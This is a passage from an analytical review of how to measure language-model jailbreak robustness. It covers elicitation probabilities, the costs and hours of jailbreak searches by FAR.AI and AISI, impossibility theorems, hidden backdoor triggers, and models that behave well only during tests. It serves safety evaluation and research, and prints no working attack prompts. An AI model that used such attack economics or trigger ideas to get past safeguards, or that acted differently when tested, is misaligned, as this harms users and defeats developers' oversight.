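The same measurements show that one prompt's elicitation probability reveals little about those of similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, none intended as a jailbreak. For the model Phi-4, the estimated elicitation probability was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobia, but 19% for its riskiest rewording. Moshood and colleagues found that rewordings rarely turn a refusal into compliance. These results suggest that rewording a request often changes the elicitation probability substantially even when the model still refuses.

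Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they appear to have split the rewordings at random instead of keeping each request's rewordings together. Nearly every request would then have had rewordings in both groups, so the result is little evidence that the predictions would be as close for new kinds of requests.

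Pernice and Aranguri blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of an unsafe copy with its refusal direction removed, and measure how often the blend complies with a request. As the original model's share of the blend grows, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line, which they extend to estimate the original model's compliance rate. They tested this on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, predicting which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. The method did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer sampled responses. They observed the straight line in one model and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

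*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets even rarer events, with probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9, by splitting each one into a chain of more common events. For example, an event with probability 10^−8 can be split into eight successive thresholds, each passed by 10% of the outputs that reach it. Each 10% probability is easy to measure, and multiplying all eight gives the probability of the rare event.

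Steering or blending a model requires access to its internals, which a developer has but an outside red team usually does not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers two frontier models without that access, though it measures excessive use of computing resources, not jailbreaks. It also points out that an ordinary search for failures can't replace these methods, because a search may find the worst prompt but doesn't show how often such a prompt would turn up.

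### Failures that leave no trace in the sample

A forecast from near misses, like the rule of three, requires the test prompts to come from the same source as the deployment prompts. Both can fail against an adaptive attacker, who changes the source. The forecast also requires the highest test scores to lie on the same line as the highest deployment scores.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers a case in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. Testers who sent a million prompts would probably miss it, but a deployment that received ten billion would get about a hundred like it. If the other prompts are of a different kind, their scores give no sign of it, and the extended line passes far below the real maximum. The rule of three would still be correct, since it only bounds the failure rate at about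 three in a million, but the forecast makes a stronger claim that would be wrong in this case.

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the sources of error in the straight-line forecast. Chance variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that 34% of forecasts were too low. If the true tail curves away from the line, the error can go in either direction. A rare kind of prompt missing from the test always biases the forecast downward.

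They also tested the forecast on real chatbot prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest value among 2,050 others. That deployment was only about eight times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues went up to 900 times, and a real deployment could be millions of times larger.

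No formula can solve this problem if the common prompts contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that a line fitted to a small sample of its scores predicts the highest scores in a large one. In their main test, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Fine-tuning cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords not seen in training, and it made leaks much less likely.

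But the training data included the strong attacks, so the method still depends on someone having thought of them. Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful, because a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, past the part the score measures. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in longer replies and found no leaks.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as prompts arrive. A new kind of prompt would raise the forecast soon after users began sending it. The developer might get a warning before the first harmful answer if the early prompts were near misses, but not if the very first prompt worked.

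## Attackers who search instead of sampling

The rule of three and the near-miss forecast both assume that a model's users send random prompts. An attacker picks prompts deliberately and keeps going until one works. A bound from random testing applies to an attacker only if we can limit how far their choices differ from the testers'.

### How far a sampled bound stretches

The earlier limit for users whose prompts differ from the testers' also applies to an attacker. Let Q(x) be the probability that the testers draw prompt x, and A(x) the probability that the attacker sends it. If A(x) ≤ κQ(x) for every x, the attacker's success rate per attempt is at most κp, where p is the testers' failure rate. After a million clean tests, p is below about three in a million, so at κ = 1,000,000 the limit is about 300%, which is useless because no success rate can exceed 100%.

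An attacker can reach a κ of a million just by fixing the first six tokens of a prompt. If test prompts have a perplexity of 10, a typical six-token opening has a probability of 10^−6. An attacker who always starts with that opening, and otherwise writes exactly as the testers do, makes those prompts a million times as likely. An attacker who always sends the same typical 20-token prompt has a κ of about 10^20.

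This limit can't be tightened, because an attacker can reach it. Suppose the model always fails on a fraction p of the testers' prompts, three in a million, and never fails on the rest. An attacker who sends only the failing prompts, in the same relative proportions as the testers, has a κ of 1/p, about 333,000, and succeeds every time.

The bound holds for some attackers who search only a little. Suppose an attacker draws k prompts from the testers' own generator and sends whichever looks most promising. This attacker can send prompt x only if x is among the k draws. The probability of that is at most kQ(x), so κ is at most k. With a thousand draws, the chance that the chosen prompt works is still below 0.3%.

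The risk from a more determined attacker depends on their best prompt rather than the average across prompts. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measure the highest elicitation probability among the prompts an attacker tries within a budget, estimating each probability from the model's most likely continuations. Four small open-weight models refused all 100 plain harmful requests when they always picked the most likely next token. But for one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.4% for the plain requests and 91% for the worst of 18 known jailbreak templates.

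On three of the four models, every request got a harmful answer with at least one template. With 1,800 sampled answers per request, a few judge errors could have inflated this result.

### Why searching is cheaper than covering

Suppose exactly one of the 10^100 possible 20-token prompts is a jailbreak. If every other prompt gets the same refusal, an attacker can only guess. But if each answer revealed how many tokens were correct, the attacker could find the jailbreak one position at a time, in at most 20 × 100,000, or two million, queries. Real models reveal far less, though an attacker still learns more from a partial answer than from a refusal. The earlier proof that adapting saves no queries relied on every query getting the same answer.

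Attackers also need only one success. If one prompt in a million is a jailbreak, random guessing finds one after a million tries on average, whether there are 10^10 possible prompts or 10^100. A defender who wants to establish claim A by testing has to check every possible prompt.

The defender's work doesn't have to grow with the size of the space either. In the erase-and-check defence, one correct label on a plain request covers about 10^100 possible endings. The count is exponential because it assumes that prompts are checked one by one, which neither the attacker nor the defender has to do.

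### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which can combine into more than 10^8 variants. They tested 1,000 random variants and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. The harmful requests came from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A variant counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

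| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The random sample contained at most one in 100,000 of the possible variants, yet about one in 16 of the sampled variants tried on Grok 4.5 was universal. The expert's success rate was 12 times the random rate on Grok 4.5 and 26 times on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the expert had not tuned the variants to any model. The inequality above implies that the expert's κ relative to random draws was at least about 26.

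Even crude feedback lowers an attacker's costs. In a second set of estimates, Timm and colleagues compared an attacker who tests every variant on about 100 requests with one who first tries each variant on eight and drops it if it fails on more than half. This check cuts the estimated cost from $719 to $102 for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5, and by a factor of about five to eleven across the domains where they found universal jailbreaks.

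The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24. The second set of estimates, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming a jailbreak, gives $206. All the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. If 1,000 random variants are tested and none is a universal jailbreak, up to 0.3% of the pool, or 300,000 variants, could still be universal jailbreaks. This gives a lower bound of $14,000 on an attacker's average cost, with 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues make the stronger claim that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. But if the average were exactly $14,000, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding before spending that much. The same lower bound appears for Grok 4.5 on biological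 weapons, where the search found nothing, so it can't show that Fable 5 is better defended than Grok 4.5 in that area.

The automated judge may also have missed some successes. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If its misses were spread evenly, a variant that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The check used answers from older models as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the error rate for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could differ.

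### Programs that learn from refusals

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) includes attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which FAR.AI excluded. It revises *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026) and adds Fable 5.1. It uses five judge models, at least four of which must agree that an answer is harmful.

| Attack on 7,826 harmful requests | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
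|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, six attempts per request | at most 1.0% broken | at most 0.2% | not tested |
| One tailored rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Search guided by the model's answers | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

A developer who tested Fable 5 only with fixed disguises would have seen 17 harmful answers in 46,956 attempts. A search program, run by a much smaller open-weight model with no human help, got harmful answers to one request in 20.

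Feedback explains only part of that gap. About half of the search program's successes against Fable 5 came at the first of its three steps, probably before it had received any of the model's answers. Each search also counts as one attempt, even though it can send many prompts.

The ranking of the models is less certain. Fable 5 returned text in only 56% of the attempts that used search or tailored rewording. Searches that got a reply from it succeeded 9.7% of the time, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacking model, which could have raised its figures.

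Franco's 5.0% is consistent with FAR.AI's zero because the search program wrote new prompts for each request, while a universal jailbreak has to work on most of a domain with the same technique. The two tests also used different requests. On cybersecurity, where Anthropic concentrated its safeguards, the search broke only 0.6% of requests on Fable 5, compared with 11.4% on Opus 4.8.

### Hours of expert work

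The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its specialists take to jailbreak a model. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. For biological misuse, finding one took them ten minutes on one leading model, using a publicly known weakness. On another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new technique.

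The effort needed to jailbreak a single model also varies with the type of request. According to AISI's Xander Davies, the specialists needed about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much developers invest in defences. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public red-teaming contest.

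Results from 2026 are similar. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to turn up similar methods.

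FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 variants on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak on either. Part of the difference from AISI's results may come from OpenAI's fixes, since AISI tested earlier versions of the safeguards. The two organisations also measured different things, because FAR.AI ran a prepared list of attacks while AISI's specialists could keep working on whatever looked promising.

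A single time to jailbreak gives only a rough estimate of the average time. If jailbreaks are found at random at a constant rate, finding one after six hours gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 237 hours for the average. AISI would need to repeat the test with several independent teams to narrow this range much.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* instead gives a refusal rate for the company's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing and attacked the model with improved automated red-teamers. The improvement is large, but a refusal rate on a chosen set of attacks doesn't show how many hours a specialist would need to find a new jailbreak.

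### A claim about effort

Since testing can't establish claim A, developers can replace it with a version of claim C that includes how much work went into the search. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to prompts, so after T hours without a jailbreak they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. If experts find none in 3,000 hours, the bound for people like them is about one jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

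The number of possible finds grows with the number of attackers. A hundred people working 40 hours a week put in 4,000 hours, so they could still make four finds a week. To lower this group's limit to one find a year, testers would need 624,000 hours without a find, or about 300 years of full-time work by one person.

By the same formula, after T clean hours of testing, an attacker with B hours succeeds with a probability of at most 1 − e^(−3B/T). That limit is 95% if the attacker has as many hours as the testers spent. To get it below 5%, testers need about 58 times as many clean hours as the attacker has, or about 5,800 for an attacker with 100.

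Developers already publish rough claims of this type. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype defence withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming for universal jailbreaks. To turn such a claim into a bound, readers need the number of hours, the testers' skill, access and goal, and the version of the model they attacked.

Anthropic's draft severity scale also accounts for effort. A technique already public gets the top score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. A shared measure of effort could help regulators treat companies consistently. Forkast pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly despite AISI's findings, whereas the US government had suspended Fable 5 over a jailbreak in June.

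### Where the clean-hours bound fails

The calculation assumes that attackers are no more skilled than the testers. Suppose novices who could never have succeeded worked 2,900 of the 3,000 hours, and specialists worked the other 100. The bound for specialists is then 3/100, or one find per 33 hours. The Fable 5 bounty produced two jailbreaks in roughly 1,000 hours, while AISI's specialists needed only a few hours for their first. Even allowing for different conditions, that gap is far too wide to justify pooling the hours.

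A constant rate is also doubtful, because a searcher builds on earlier work. Suppose the rate rises in proportion to the time a person has spent, so that it is a·t after t hours. The expected number of finds in t hours is then a·t²/2. If 100 testers each spend 30 hours and find nothing, the expected total is 45,000a, and the 95% upper limit on a is 1/15,000. One attacker who works for 300 hours could then have a 95% chance of success. Under a constant rate, the 95% limit on the same attacker's chance would be 26%.

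Both calculations use the same 3,000 clean hours. Ruling out a persistent attacker therefore requires some testers to work on the problem for as long as that attacker would, because many short sessions can't replace long ones.

The rate could also fall over time if people find the easy jailbreaks first and then run out of ideas. The clean-hours bound would then be too pessimistic about attackers who keep using the same ideas, but it would not apply to someone with a new one.

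AI attackers cause a further problem because their hours cost little and their skill changes. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a new program searches ten times as fast as the testers did, the testers' 3,000 hours are equivalent to only 300 hours of the program's search, and the limit rises to one find per 100 hours. Someone can also run a thousand copies at once. For such attackers, it makes more sense to set the budget in dollars than in hours, and developers have to repeat the test whenever the programs improve.

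### Monitoring and fast repair

An effort claim is most useful when the developer can also respond to what attackers find. The average number of jailbreaks open at any time equals the rate of new finds multiplied by how long each one stays open. If attackers found four a week and the developer took four weeks to notice and repair each one, 16 would be open on average. If the developer took one day, the average would be about 0.6. Reducing the limit by the same factor through testing alone would require 84,000 clean hours instead of 3,000.

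Searching can also expose the attacker. Participants in the Fable 5 bounty made about 100 attempts an hour. At that pace, one find per 1,000 hours takes roughly 100,000 attempts, nearly all of which fail. If the developer closed each account after 100 blocked attempts, the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts. Stronger safeguards and monitoring reinforce each other because a longer search leaves more evidence. An attacker can avoid some of this exposure by practising on another model and using only the finished technique on the target.

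Developers have begun to combine these measures. Anthropic uses access controls and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers, and invites researchers to report cyber jailbreaks through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. OpenAI also looks for misuse after the fact and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk.

Repair depends on someone telling the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A fix may also block only the reported version and not its close variants. The one-day figure above does not account for either problem.

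Repairing a jailbreak comes too late if a single answer has already given someone the missing step for a weapon. For requests like this, the developer has to rely on making the first jailbreak hard to find. Developers also can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and AISI notes that users can disable the separate monitoring programs on such copies.

Even a strong effort claim covers only one model. An attacker who wants help with a chemical weapon can try several, and in FAR.AI's test the cheapest to break cost $58.

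## Proofs that no finite set of tests suffices

The covering argument is meant to show that there are too many prompts to test. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions using logic, probability theory and cryptography. Most of their theorems are intended to prove that a jailbreak exists, so a theorem that applied to a real model would refute claim A, not just leave it unproved.

### A proof modelled on Gödel's theorem

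On 9 June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), by the NIST scientist Vassilev, contains the proof. It adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version of the theorem, by Gregory Chaitin, about the lengths of computer programs.

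1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. If prompts can have any length, there are infinitely many, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are at most n bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
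3. Suppose that a checker, which accepts only valid proofs, accepted a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it found such a pair, and output that x.
4. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For large n, it is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof.

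These steps prove that some true statements about blocked prompts have no proof that the checker accepts. But the statements are about program lengths, not about whether a prompt gets past the guardrails. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow, because the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. A policy that blocked every prompt would satisfy all the theorem's conditions, and nobody could jailbreak it.

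Vassilev also gives a version for prompts that fit in a finite context window, the most text a model can process at once. n still grows in the proof, which doesn't work for bounded prompts, because a program can output any prompt by containing it. A prompt of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 million bits, so once n is well above 17 million, the statement in step 2 is false for every prompt. The searching program also has to include the policy's code. If the policy uses a classifier with a billion 16-bit parameters, this code could take 16 billion bits, and then step 4 no longer produces a contradiction.

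For bounded prompts, the conclusion can also be false, since exhaustive testing could show that the form with ten menus has no jailbreaks.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a sounder argument of this kind, in which the unprovable statement is the safety claim itself. An AI writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. Suppose a program searches for a solution to a puzzle and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Rules that could certify every safe program would therefore identify every unsolvable puzzle of this kind, which is impossible by Alan Turing's work on the halting problem.

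This proof needs programs that can run forever. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can check every program, although for some programs no reliable check is much faster than running them to the limit. A chatbot's answers have a maximum length, so the theorem doesn't make their safety undecidable.

### Bringing out an unlikely behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊. The probability of a text s is

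P(s) = α × P₋(s) + (1 − α) × P₊(s),

where α is the weight of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

weight of P₋ / weight of P₊ = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

A prompt that P₋ is much more likely to produce than P₊ therefore shifts the model towards P₋, even if α is tiny.

The theorem has two further premises. P₋ must keep behaving badly whatever the prompt, and the two sources must remain distinguishable. This means that when the prompt consists of text from P₋, each extra sentence adds more than some β > 0 to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s), on average. After k sentences, the ratio is typically at least e^(βk), which outweighs a small α once k exceeds ln(1/α)/β. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt with

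(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough. Behaviour scores run from −1 to 1, and ε is how far the model's average score may stay above the highest average that P₋ can have.

The table uses ε = 0.1 and two values of β, 5 and 20, the ends of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

| Starting weight α | Sentences needed if β = 5 | Sentences needed if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
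| 10^−3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10^−9 | 5 | 2 |
| 10^−30 | 15 | 4 |
| 10^−100 | 47 | 12 |

The length of the attacker's text grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making bad behaviour vastly rarer adds a few dozen sentences at most. If the developer puts fixed safety instructions before every prompt, the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to their length. Generating 100 answers and returning the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence to the attacker's text at β = 5. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more in total because the model's refusals shift the weights back towards P₊.

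Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used its text to prompt the original. The original's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. The same method gave a β about five times smaller for the version without safety training. They conjecture from this that safety training may make bad behaviour less likely but easier to bring out. They tested traits such as disagreeableness, and the theory scores only the model's next sentence, so the results don't show that the method would produce long, working instructions for a weapon.

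The theorem doesn't cover every behaviour that has a positive probability, although Wolf and colleagues summarise it that way. Suppose a model's answers don't depend on its prompt and one in a billion is harmful, so no prompt can make a harmful answer more likely. This model doesn't fit the mixture the theorem assumes, because one harmful sentence doesn't make another more likely. Whether a real model fits the mixture for a particular kind of harm is an empirical question.

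For models that do fit, limiting the length of prompts is unlikely to help much. At β = 5, the formula gives a length of 1,000 sentences or more only if α is below about 10^−2,170. Wolf and colleagues suggest that length limits could in theory protect a well-aligned model, but their formula gives a length that is enough to bring out the behaviour, and a shorter prompt may also work.

### Harmful answers that training leaves possible

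*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) splits each prompt into a *concept*, such as building a bomb, and a *query*, the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. For each concept, the model assigns probabilities to a set of possible answers, some harmful and some safe. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p. If p is 1%, an attacker with a jailbreak needs at most about 100 tries on average to get a harmful answer.

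In their proof, Su and colleagues assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, and that the attacker can find queries that move the model's answer probabilities a distance ε towards the harmful region.

1. Treat each possible set of answer probabilities as a point in a space with one coordinate per answer.
2. The attacker fails only if the model's point is safe and more than ε away from every harmful point. Let v be the share of the space where this is true. If there are many harmful answers, v is tiny.
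3. Treat the trained model as a random draw from the models that training might have produced. Let g be the most that training concentrates these models in the out-of-reach region, compared with an even spread over the whole space.
4. The chance that the model lands out of reach is at most g × v, so the attacker succeeds with probability at least 1 − g × v.

The theorem again uses high-dimensional geometry, but applies it to answers instead of prompts. If v is one in a million and g is 1,000, the attacker succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. If g is a million, the lower limit is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues call the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but it doesn't specify g, and the purpose of safety training is to raise g.

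The theorem doesn't depend on prompt length, and it applies to models that nobody has tampered with. But it can't show how much effort an attack would take, because it assumes that the attacker can find suitable queries.

The assumption that harmful answers remain possible is plausible. A standard form of safety training penalises a model for moving away from its starting version. At the optimum, this multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a positive factor, so the probability may become tiny but never reaches zero. Su and colleagues changed the penalty for harmful requests to keep the model close to how its starting version responds when given a safety reminder. In tests on a small model, this lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on one collection of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. Reductions of any size are compatible with the assumption,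 which requires only that the probability of harmful answers stays above zero.

### Hidden triggers

Someone can also build a model that fails only when the prompt contains a secret string of 128 random bits, which fits into eight tokens. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible strings, and testers who know nothing about the secret have to try half of them on average. A billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered about one string in 780 billion. The argument is the same as for a bump between the tests, with a discrete secret in place of a location.

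Testers who have the model's weights might find the string there, but cryptography can prevent that too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a malicious company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input to get the output it wants. They prove two results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions:

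- The company can add such a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can only send queries, and doesn't have the key, can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ.
- For two simple training methods, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the full model and its training data.

The second result doesn't extend to the way companies train large language models. But the first shows that clean tests can't establish claim A for a model from an untrusted source, even if prompts are short.

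In this case a jailbreak certainly exists, because someone put it there. The key's owner can use it with almost no effort, while anyone else would have to break the cryptography. Claim A is therefore false, but claim C may still hold against every attacker without the key. A separate filter could also block the harmful answer, even if its developers didn't know the trigger, unless the same company had built a backdoor into the filter.

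None of this suggests that ordinary training creates such triggers by accident, and some saboteurs couldn't create them either. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. The training process has to learn the rule from those examples, so a rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn any rule that was installed by running the same process. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who writes directly to the weights. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which a red team that has found nothing doesn't have.

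The absence of signs of testing can trigger unsafe behaviour, just as a secret string can. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers models that can recognise such signs. A finite set of tests may then be unable to distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only during tests.

### Filters outside the model

The theorems of Wolf and colleagues and of Su and colleagues concern the model alone. A filter that blocks prompts resembling P₋ or removes harmful answers changes the system, so the theorems' conclusions no longer follow. Vassilev says his analysis includes output checks, but his argument has the same gap with or without them.

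Other theorems are about filters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, hide a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. They also prove that for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can pick out the harmful answers, even if it runs longer than the model.

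Both results rest on cryptographic assumptions and show only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may be contrived. They also note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the result about answers matters more for cases such as a business plan with hidden consequences than for plain bomb instructions. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety. Fable 5's probe reads the model's activations, so it isn't that kind of filter.

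*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no continuous defence wrapped around a model can eliminate every failure while keeping the model useful. Continuity is a natural assumption for points in a ball, but it is hard to apply to prompts made of separate tokens.

### Making attacks too expensive

A model can be highly robust in practice even if one of these theorems applies to it. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude that impossibility theorems based on logical deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also find that some impossibility theorems are too specific or have hidden assumptions that limit their use. A model with one jailbreak among 10^100 prompts and a model that fails on every tenth prompt both lack a 100% guarantee, but the difference matters a great deal to users.

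Pérez-Acle explicitly does not claim that deployed AI agents fail. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggested that the obstacle comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. A gatekeeper can also avoid approving anything unsafe by refusing some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that such a gatekeeper, if its rules are n bits long, must refuse a safe program of about n bits, so it inevitably loses some usefulness. Anthropic accepts a similar loss when it sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests.

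Attackers don't choose programs or prompts at random, though, and Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing contrived examples. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case. The theft is a good reason to test for puzzles and hidden instructions like those in the proofs, but we can't tell from it how often such attacks would work.

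Vassilev also thinks defenders can achieve a lot. He notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding jailbreaks, and in NIST's announcement he recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly from successful attacks. He aims for a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This is a version of claim C with the budget measured in money, and it doesn't depend on his theorem, because even if infinitely many jailbreaks existed, the cheapest one to find could still cost more than any attacker could pay.

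He cites the precedent of ordinary software, where finding and using an unknown flaw has often taken the resources of a state. He acknowledges that language models may be harder to protect, because people can hide harmful intent in ordinary language in practically unlimited ways. FAR.AI's estimates show that defences can raise the price of an attack considerably, but even $14,000 would not deter a state or a well-funded criminal group.

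Attackers can also share the cost. If a jailbreak costs $1 million to find and 1,000 people use it, each needs to contribute only $1,000. Vassilev warns that when a weakness is found in one company's system, attackers usually soon exploit it in others that share it. Fast updates help because attackers have less reason to pay for a jailbreak that will stop working within a day.
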